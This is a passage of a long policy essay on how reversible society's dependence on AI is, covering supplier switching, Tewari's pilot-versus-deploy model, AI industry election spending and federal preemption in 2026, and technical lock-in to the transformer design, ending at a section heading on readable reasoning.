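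A government can also forbid its agencies from using a supplier. In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to provide a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, but they could still buy AI from other companies.

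Changing supplier and doing without AI require different preparations. To change supplier, a firm needs contracts it can end, data it can move, and software that works with more than one model. To do without AI, it needs a tested fallback, which the hospital in the first section lacked. A bank that could switch among three AI suppliers in an afternoon might still be unable to process a loan by hand. Being able to switch would protect it if one supplier failed or raised its prices, but not if a government had to halt all the most capable models because they shared a dangerous flaw.

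### Keeping a firm's options open

In Tewari's model of when to adopt AI, a firm can deploy it fully now, run a pilot, or wait. Full deployment earns money immediately but ties the firm to a system that may not benefit much from later improvements. A firm that runs a pilot earns nothing from it but learns to use AI well. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm doesn't learn anything. In the next period, a firm that ran a pilot or waited can see how good AI has become and deploy it only if that is profitable.

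Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, uses these illustrative values, which are not estimates for real firms:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m₀ | Quality of AI today | 1 |
| M, μ | Quality next period, and its expected value | Varies |
| k₀ | The firm's skill at using AI | 0.8 |
| d | Skill gained from full deployment | 0.2 |
| ℓ | Skill gained from a pilot | 0.4 |
| I | Cost of full deployment, all of it sunk | 2 |
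| p | Cost of a pilot | 0.12 |
| δ | Present value of one unit of profit next period | 0.95 |
| ρ | Share of later improvement that a system installed now can use | Varies |

The values of the three choices are:

Deploy = k₀m₀ − I + δ(k₀ + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

Pilot = −p + δ × the average of max[(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0]

Wait = δ × the average of max[k₀M − I, 0]

If μ is 1.8 and ρ is 20 percent, deploying now is worth −0.098, the pilot 0.117 and waiting 0.014, so the firm should run the pilot. If the system could use 80 percent of later improvements, deploying now would be the best choice, worth 0.358. The break-even share depends on how fast the firm expects AI to improve.

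| Expected quality next period | Pilot | Wait | Share of improvement that justifies deploying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.103 | 0.000 | 66% |
| 1.8 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 73% |

Moderate progress in AI makes early deployment easier to justify, because a flexible system benefits from later improvements. But very fast progress makes early deployment harder to justify, because a firm that has learned from a pilot can buy a much better system later. Greater uncertainty about future quality favors both waiting, as in Pindyck's example, and running pilots.

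Tewari works for an investment firm that specializes in AI and business software, and the model leaves out the cost of making a system flexible. More importantly for judging dependence, nothing in the model measures whether a firm could stop using AI. The share ρ measures only how easily the firm can move to better AI. A firm could follow the advice, stay free to change AI models every year, and still lose every employee who knew the old method.

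Competition can also push firms into deploying too early. In the case where the pilot is worth 0.117 and deploying now is worth −0.098, suppose that any firm that holds back loses 0.25 because customers leave for rivals that have adopted. The pilot is then worth −0.133 and waiting −0.236, so deploying is the best choice even though it loses 0.098. If every firm reasons this way, they all deploy and lose money, though they would all have gained if every firm had run a pilot instead. Tewari allows for a cost of delay but leaves out how rivals' decisions create it.

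A fallback that works for one firm may fail when every firm needs it at once. Suppose 100 insurance offices each plan to hire ten temporary clerks if their AI fails, but only 200 people in the region still know the work. Any one office could carry out its plan, and a manager who tested it would conclude that adoption was reversible. But if all the systems stopped at once, the offices would need 1,000 clerks. A regulator therefore has to test firms' plans together, much as bank regulators ask what would happen if many depositors wanted their money on the same day.

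### Electricity and other useful dependencies

Many economists would see nothing unusual in this. Modern cities can't function for long without electricity, and few people regret adopting it. Keeping enough clerks, candles and horses to replace every modern tool would waste a lot of labor. Van de Sande and colleagues make a milder version of this argument about medicine, comparing AI with calculators and autopilot. They write that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and put their attention elsewhere, which is harmless if institutions preserve the skills needed when the tool fails.

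For most current uses of AI, dependence is probably not a serious concern. A firm that can no longer write advertisements without a language model has lost little that society needs to protect. Dependence matters if an interruption would do serious harm, or if people may someday have good reason to stop using the system.

The comparison with electricity fails if AI systems themselves become dangerous. A generator restores the same service during a power cut, and an open-weight model on a hospital's own computers could serve as a similar backup if its supplier failed. But if AI systems were dangerous, running more of them would not be a safe fallback, and the hospital would need staff who could work without any. A power cut is also obvious, whereas an AI system can keep running while giving wrong answers that perhaps only someone who still knows the job would notice. Heavy automation has weakened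 pilots' manual flying skills, according to the Polish study, so pilots who use autopilot also have reason to keep practicing.

The comparison also assumes that suppliers remain under control. Electricity companies have sold power for over a century under rules that governments can change, and a power station has no influence over what its customers believe. Dependence on AI could give the companies that supply it more bargaining power over governments, and in the extreme case contribute to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government could more easily refuse a supplier's demands if its hospitals and tax offices could operate for a month without AI.

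## Judging whether the window for regulation is closing

Many supporters of AI regulation want it soon, partly because suppliers gain bargaining power when others depend on them. They argue that as AI companies grow, they become able to block rules that legislatures would have passed a few years earlier. A government that waited for better evidence about AI might then be unable to act on it. The argument resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that the obstacle here is the industry's political power. In the extreme case, called regulatory capture, the officials who are supposed to control an industry end up serving it.

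The claim that the window is closing holds only if companies can now stop rules that they couldn't have stopped before, and large political budgets don't prove that they can. Public concern about AI is growing too, and if it grows faster than the companies' influence, regulation will become easier to pass.

### How long each kind of influence lasts

The durations in this table are rough judgments.

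| Source of influence | How long it lasts | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Election spending | One or two elections | A costly defeat, or voters who resent the money |
| Lobbying | Months to a few years | A new government or a scandal |
| Expertise and staff | Probably several years | Governments hiring and training their own experts |
| Investment that governments rely on | As long as the boom, perhaps longer | A slump, or local opposition |
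| Federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws | Decades, unless the law has an expiry date | Another act of Congress |

AI companies modeled their election spending on the crypto industry's. The crypto industry's group, Fairshake, is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which, according to The Argument, probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose rules for crypto. Two years later the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that he won anyway. Much of Fairshake's power over Congress had come from lawmakers' fear of it.

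Lobbying can achieve more than election spending, but its victories may not last long either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the Trump administration for months, and in December 2025 it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset then turned Congress against the sales. By late November, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, and Nvidia had halted the shipments. The policy lasted less than a year, but if the chips had already been in China, reversing it would not have brought them back.

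AI companies have influence over regulation partly because they employ many of the people who understand frontier models. A legislator who wants to know whether an audit requirement is practical may have to ask the developers it would cover. Staff also move between government and industry, so companies gain people who know how agencies work, and officials who hope to move have a reason not to antagonize a future employer. The effect on policy is hard to measure, since an official who has taken a company's advice may simply have found it convincing. A government could reduce its reliance on companies by building up its own technical staff, but that would take years.

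Investment works differently, because politicians may protect the industry without being asked. AI companies' capital spending supports construction jobs and tax revenue, and their share prices affect pensions. Nvidia alone lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned on November 12. Its board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors. Armed forces that use AI also have a reason to keep its suppliers healthy. But this influence has limits too. Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development" (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), but within about a year he halted data center permits. The Pentagon was willing to punish Anthropic in February 2026 because it could buy from other suppliers, though doing without all of them would have been much harder.

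### What the midterm elections showed

The US elections of November 3, 2026 were the first large test of the AI industry's election spending. Two networks of super PACs did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, according to Scripps News (2026). According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave the money on the condition that the group not spend it on elections, though it could free up other donors' money for that purpose.

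NDTV Profit gives these records for the two networks:

| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races undecided at the time |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future therefore won at least 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent. These figures are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which one party almost always wins. A group whose spending had no effect could back 40 candidates who each had a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance. On average, 43 of the 48 would win, a success rate of 90 percent.

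Fairshake's record is a real example of this. The group claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. White finds that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Backing a candidate who is certain to win can still help a group, because the winner may be more willing to take its calls. NDTV Profit points out that such access is most useful for blocking or weakening bills, since a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto. But the group can't count on the winner's loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

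Alex Bores was the network's most prominent target. As a member of New York's state assembly, he co-wrote the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier models, and in June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million in his support. Bores came second. The spending against him may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*) and then pledged to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores (Fortune, 2026).

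It isn't clear that the money hurt Bores. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, mentions a Bloomberg-backed super PAC that spent $10 million on him. Some observers thought the attacks had raised Bores's profile by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. Leading the Future did not celebrate his defeat. A person familiar with its strategy, quoted in a press report on the website of the advocacy group Encode, said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Brockman later withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. If the network wanted to frighten other legislators, it had made its threat less credible within months.

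It also avoided close contests in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest late spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, by Stan's count, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Republicans in close House races in North Carolina and Montana also lost, after the network had spent more than $500,000 on each.

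The cautious conclusion from these defeats is that AI money was not enough to overcome a strong national trend. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Republicans without AI money lost too. The defeats don't prove that the money repelled voters. Isolating its effect would require comparing candidates who received it with similar candidates who did not, and the networks entered too few contested races for that.

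The poll results on how much voters cared seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the pollsters asked different questions. In an NBC exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin cite, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). A voter who cares most about prices may still count data centers as a major factor, especially if she blames them for her electricity bill.

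Voters were clearer about what they wanted. In an NBC poll, two-thirds of them said AI would do society more harm than good, and opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey in which 52 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats opposed a data center in their own community. This opposition makes it risky for politicians to side with the industry, but it may not lead to support for rules on frontier models, because someone who objects to noise and water use may have no opinion about safety audits.

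### How preemption could close the window

Preemption is the channel most likely to have lasting effects. States have passed most American AI rules, and a single federal law could override many of them. Two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, trace the attempts so far.

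| Date | Step | Legal effect by December 2026 | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | None; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | Nothing to undo |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which sets up a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband funds from them | Directs federal agencies but repeals no state law | A later president's order |
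| March 20, 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None without Congress | Nothing to undo |
| July 1, 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | None until the commission adopts it, and open to challenge after that | A later commission, or a court |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers | None unless Congress passes it | After passage, another act of Congress |

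After more than a year of attempts, Congress had not enacted a statute preempting state AI laws, but the executive steps still had some effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

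The White House wrote to the Utah senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the senate. But its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to reintroduce the bill next session. If it passes then, the White House will have delayed it by about a year.

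A statute would be much harder to reverse. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can usually block changes to existing law. This rule now protects the states, since supporters of preemption need 60 votes to override them. If a preemption law passed, the rule would protect the companies instead, because repeal would also take 60 votes.

If each two-year Congress had a 10 percent chance of repealing the law, it would have an even chance of still being in force after about 13 years. If the chance of repeal were 5 percent, it would have an even chance of lasting about 27 years. With an expiry date, the law would end unless its supporters found the votes to renew it. A House draft from June 2026 had such a limit, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal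 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia objected to a three-year provision, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Training efficiency could improve 27-fold in that time, as in the overhang example, but a three-year ban is still a far smaller commitment than an indefinite one.

The wording of a federal law also determines how much state regulation it would prevent. A federal ceiling bars states from going further than Congress does, while a federal floor allows it. If Congress required developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, a ceiling would void a state's 15-day deadline and a floor would let it stand. The FRONTIER Act began closer to a ceiling. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.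 On November 19, after the elections, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, announced a version with a floor. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change by the end of the month. Fox News (2026) reported in May that Leading the Future had supported him in his primary.

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That makes an industry-friendly federal ceiling on state regulation unlikely before the next Congress begins in January 2029, though Democrats might accept one if companies offered audits and incident reporting in return. Anyone who wants to keep state regulation possible therefore needs to read the preemption clauses of bills that strengthen regulation as well as those of bills that weaken it. Democrats also can't easily pass strong federal rules over Republican opposition,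 because they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster and Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. For the next two years, states will probably have more room to act than Congress.

### The companies' case for one rulebook

Companies have reasonable arguments for national rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, cites conflicting duties, such as laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. A large company can pay lawyers to work out how to comply, but a small one might withdraw from a state whose rules are too difficult to follow.

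National rules also suit some dangers better. A model that helps someone build a weapon is a threat in every state, wherever its developer is based. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association accepts federal oversight of national and international risks, but wants states to keep authority over how people use AI in areas they already regulate.

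CCIA's largest estimate, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, is weaker than these arguments because it rests on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. Nearly all of the savings would be extra tax revenue that its economist attributes to faster adoption. The concern about small companies also has little bearing on frontier safety laws, which usually apply only to developers that can afford enormous training runs.

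A national standard can be strong or weak, so wanting one doesn't settle what it should contain. Alan Butler of EPIC proposes that Congress find the strongest protections that states have adopted and match them nationally. A company that mainly wants consistency could accept that, but one that would accept only a weaker standard is asking for less regulation. That may be defensible, but it needs a separate argument.

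Supporters of stricter rules also have commercial interests. The researcher Molly White told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between Anthropic and OpenAI (WYSU, 2026). Audits and reporting duties cost an established developer relatively little and could discourage new rivals. Regulatory capture can therefore mean strict rules that suit the largest companies.

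The split in industry funding still weakens the claim that the window for regulation is closing. Public First outspent Leading the Future and helped Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado, win seats in Congress. But NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI. Although they disagree about safeguards, a candidate who wanted to stop frontier development altogether would probably get little money from either.

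### Rules delayed and rules passed

The best evidence that the window is closing is that governments have weakened or delayed existing rules. Colorado's law is one example, and the European Union's AI Act is another. The EU has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. In September 2026 the White House and six AI companies signed an entirely voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

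None of these is hard to reverse legally. The European duties are still law and will take effect unless legislators delay them again, so a second postponement would be more worrying than the first. The next American government could replace the voluntary accord with a statute. The accord may do more harm by reducing the pressure for a law, since officials can point to it when people demand regulation. How much it matters will depend on whether the companies keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive.

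States have nonetheless kept passing laws while the companies have grown. California enacted a transparency law for frontier developers in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. California's move from a vetoed bill to a milder law suggests that companies can often weaken rules even if they can't prevent them, an effect that a count of laws passed would miss.

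Incidents have also increased the pressure to regulate. OpenAI's breach of an Australian government portal led to an official inquiry there, and Democrats in Washington intend to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of serious incidents and advise Congress on its response. Its members will rely partly on industry contacts, so Congress may still depend on the companies to explain what went wrong.

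On balance, the American evidence up to December 2026 doesn't support the claim that the window is already closing. Companies have delayed and diluted rules, but the most ambitious attempt to block them lost by 99 votes to 1, and politicians of both parties now see a risk in defending the industry. This could change, because public attention may move on while companies can keep lobbying for years. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028. A legislature that wants stronger rules has reason to act now, but it need not assume this is its last chance.

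### How long other industries held off regulation

Tobacco shows how long a well-organized industry can delay effective rules after its product is shown to be harmful. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress responded the next year with a law that put a mild warning on cigarette packs and stopped states from requiring a different one. A second law, signed in 1970, banned cigarette advertisements from radio and television but also barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no authority over it. Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009, and the same law returned some power over advertising to the states.

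The industry therefore kept federal regulators away from its product for 45 years after the Surgeon General's report, and the advertising preemption lasted about 39 years without major change. The industry suffered earlier defeats on matters the preemption didn't cover. States and cities raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion to settle lawsuits. If Congress does preempt state AI laws, the powers states keep, such as liability suits and control over their own purchases, could matter as much as those they lose.

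Banks lost their influence much faster, but only temporarily. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from many state laws against predatory lending. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and within 22 months Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created a consumer protection agency and narrowed that exemption. In 2018 Congress relaxed the act's supervision of medium-sized banks. One of the banks that benefited, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

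An industry's political power can thus collapse within two years of a disaster, or last for decades if the damage is gradual and individual cases are hard to trace to a product. In both cases, most of the harm came before the strongest rules. Millions of smokers had died by 2009, and millions of families had lost their homes by the time the Dodd-Frank Act took full effect, but the institutions that could learn from these losses had survived. A government can accept regulating after the harm when an AI failure would leave people able to respond, but it can't rely on a disaster to make regulation possible if people might never recover from it.

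## Testing for lock-in to one technical approach

Almost all leading language models are based on the transformer, a type of neural network. Developers train them first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. No legislature voted for this approach, so there is no law to repeal if it turns out to be dangerous. Developers might also find it hard to abandon, because their chips, software and staff are all suited to it.

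Lock-in occurs when switching to an alternative would cost so much that no one switches, even if the alternative is better. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about how common lock-in is, and a test that came out of their dispute can also be applied to AI.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. People from two equally large groups arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Suppose one group prefers A by 2 units of value, the other prefers B by 2, and each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they choose. At first, everyone follows their own preference. If A gets 20 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2 units, which cancels the second group's preference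 for B. Once A's lead exceeds 20, everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow.

Until then, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings in a series of coin tosses. Let T(d) be the average number of further adoptions, starting from a lead of d, before either technology is N ahead:

T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1), with T(N) = T(−N) = 0

The solution is T(d) = N² − d². From an even start, reaching a lead of 20 therefore takes 400 adoptions on average, and reaching a lead of 21, which locks in the leading approach, takes 441.

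The closing date in this model depends on the size of the lead, which anyone can measure. A technology 7 ahead has a two in three chance of winning, and one 14 ahead has a five in six chance. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives the general formulas, but its formula for equally large groups swaps the two winners.

The worse technology can win. Suppose the first group prefers A by 3 units instead of 2, which makes A better on average. B now needs a lead of more than 30 to win over everyone, while A still needs more than 20. A wins about 60 percent of the time, and B, the worse technology, wins about 40 percent.

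In another of Arthur's examples, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reprint in *Path Dependence*, all adopters are alike. A is worth 10 units to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after, although after 100 adoptions A is worth 20 and B would have been worth 34. A government could rescue B by paying newcomers just enough to choose it until it overtook A. If earlier adopters stay with A, the price of a rescue rises quickly:

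| People who have already adopted A | Value of A to the next person | Value of B to the next person | Total subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 63 |
| 50 | 15 | 4 | 207 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 435 |

Liebowitz and Margolis object that the example leaves out what people would do to avoid this result. A company that owned B could give its first 20 customers discounts totaling 63 units. The next 80 would together be about 950 units better off than with A, and the company could charge them for part of that gain. Buyers who expected many others to follow might choose B without a discount. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) excludes both possibilities by assuming that nobody owns the technologies and that their value depends only on past choices. Arthur also finds that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption eventually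 run out.

### Keyboards and reactors

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often. By 1880 Americans owned hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival designs soon did without typebars. But touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, used QWERTY from the start. Offices then had reason to buy the keyboard that most typists knew, which gave more typists reason to learn it.

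David also notes that changing a keyboard became cheaper and cheaper for manufacturers, while typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. To support his claim that the industry standardized on "the wrong system", he cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

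Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They later added that Dvorak had supervised the Navy study and that other studies showed little or no advantage for his keyboard. If the gain had been as large as David thought, firms with many typists could have made money by retraining them. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that in 1873 the layout was close to the best solution its designers could have found to a serious but temporary problem. QWERTY therefore shows that a standard can outlast its original purpose, but is poor evidence that this does much harm.

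Nuclear reactors are a more serious case. Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, dominated the market although experts considered other designs better. The US Navy had developed light water for submarines, which gave it a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors. Cowan's argument is weaker because the other designs never received equal development, so their superiority was partly a prediction. The case still resembles AI in that the dominant design was first developed for a different use. Submarines need compact reactors, but compactness is less important on land. Similarly, Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly for translation, long before anyone used it to run agents.

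### A test with three conditions

Lock-in is harmful if all of these hold:

- A better alternative exists.
- People know about it.
- Switching costs prevent them from adopting it.

Liebowitz and Margolis apply the last condition strictly. If society would lose more than it gained by switching, staying is the right decision, even if people regret how they got there. They call an outcome inefficient only if somebody could feasibly have done better with what people knew at the time.

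That standard suits an economist judging whether a market failed. Someone deciding when to take precautions also needs to look ahead, because research can reveal a better alternative while switching is still easy.

The test also requires defining "better". A developer may compare two designs by their capabilities and running costs. The public also has an interest in whether people can understand and control the system. Liebowitz and Margolis expect entrepreneurs to rescue a superior technology because they can profit from it, but a company that bears only part of the damage from an accident gains only part of the benefit of preventing one. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that bad arrangements may last a long time where nobody can own or sell the improvement.

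### Chips built for one design

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Neural networks lost out this way for decades. According to Hooker, researchers had invented backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, by 1963. But the processors of the following decades were bad at the large matrix multiplications it requires, and AI students learned programming languages designed for logic. Neural networks became practical only after researchers began to train them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

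Neural networks now have the hardware advantage. In 2019, researchers found that capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing one token at a time.

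Time and demand are bigger obstacles to a new chip than the price of designing it. Hooker puts that price at $30 million to $80 million, and the four largest spenders on data centers together now spend $80 million in less than an hour. Advanced chips cost more to design today, but even ten times as much would be less than a day's spending. Hooker reports that a new chip takes two to three years to develop and makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to build a chip for an AI design that nobody uses, and researchers can't easily prove the value of a design that runs badly on every chip they have.

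A shortage of money and staff can have the same effect. Suppose a rival design needs ten times as much computation as a transformer to reach the same level of ability, and transformers become three times as efficient every year. If enough people work on the rival to make it five times as efficient every year, it catches up after ln 10/ln(5/3), or about 4.5 years. If only a few people work on it and its efficiency doubles each year, it will need about 34 times as much computation as a transformer after three years, and it will keep falling further behind even though it could be the better design in the long run.

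This exposes a weakness in the test, which requires that people know an alternative is better. They can't know that about an alternative nobody has developed, so a thoroughly locked-in technology could pass as harmless. Before concluding that no better alternative exists, a government should ask whether anyone has tried an alternative with adequate staff, suitable chips and enough computation.

### Rival designs and safer ones

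Several rivals to the standard transformer have been at least partly tried. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. State-space models such as Mamba, introduced in 2023, instead carry forward a summary of fixed size. Developers have mostly combined such methods with the transformer. AI21 Labs did so in Jamba in 2024, and Alibaba used a related method in Qwen3-Next in 2025. Google also demonstrated an experimental text diffusion model that year.

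These hybrids are evidence against strong lock-in, since developers adopted parts of a rival design when doing so saved money. But the hybrids run on the same kinds of chips and use much the same training methods, so they don't show that developers could make a larger change. Developers' secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far the frontier models of 2026 have moved from the original transformer.

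Proposals for safer AI would change a system's purpose as well as its design. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world and answer questions with stated probabilities, without having goals of its own. People could use it for research or to estimate how likely an AI agent's next action was to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

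Under the test, Scientist AI is a possible but unproven case of harmful lock-in. The proposal is public, but nobody has shown that such a system would match current models in ability or remain safe at a similar scale. Switching might not require new chips, because the system could still use large neural networks. The greater cost would probably be lost revenue, since companies sell agents that act for their customers. In an example with invented figures, a company that earned $20 billion a year from agents and gave them up for two years would lose $40 billion, while it might spend $2 billion on training a replacement.

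Using Scientist AI only as a check on existing agents would cost much less, since the company could keep selling those agents. It would also give developers practical evidence about the new approach before anyone had to decide whether to abandon the old one.

The time needed for a switch depends on how much has to change. These are rough judgments, and only Hooker's two to three years for chip development comes from a source:

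| What changes | Work required | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Repeat the later part of training | Weeks to months |
| A design that suits existing chips | Small experiments, then a full training run | One to two years |
| A design that needs new chips | The same, plus chip development, manufacture and new software | Five years or more |
| The kind of system companies sell | Research, new products and perhaps rules that bind competitors too | Unknown, probably several years |

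### How quickly the field has changed before

AI researchers have replaced their main methods several times without waiting for old equipment to wear out. After a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, most computer vision researchers switched to similar methods within a few years. The transformer replaced earlier language models almost as fast. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model within months of OpenAI's o1.

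Consumers have also abandoned an established technology. Liebowitz and Margolis note that the Beta videotape format had a two-year head start on VHS. VHS cassettes could record for longer, which mattered more to buyers, and the market quickly switched to VHS.

Each of these alternatives offered its users something they wanted for themselves. AlexNet also ran on graphics chips that were already available, and the transformer suited those chips better than the language models it replaced did. The record is therefore good evidence that developers would leave the present approach for a more capable or cheaper one, at least if it ran on their chips. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a safer approach that was slower or earned less money.

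AI-written code should make technical changes easier. A new design often needs specialized low-level programs before it runs efficiently on a chip, and few people can write them. If an AI system could produce and test such programs in days, a small research group could test more designs fairly. Companies could also rewrite the software around their models more cheaply.

But cheaper code doesn't make a chip factory faster to build or replace the income from a canceled product. David's typewriter example also suggests that when one part of a system becomes cheap to change and another remains expensive, people adapt the cheap part to the expensive one. Cheap programming may therefore encourage designs that fit the chips companies already own.

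### Readable reasoning as a property that could be lost

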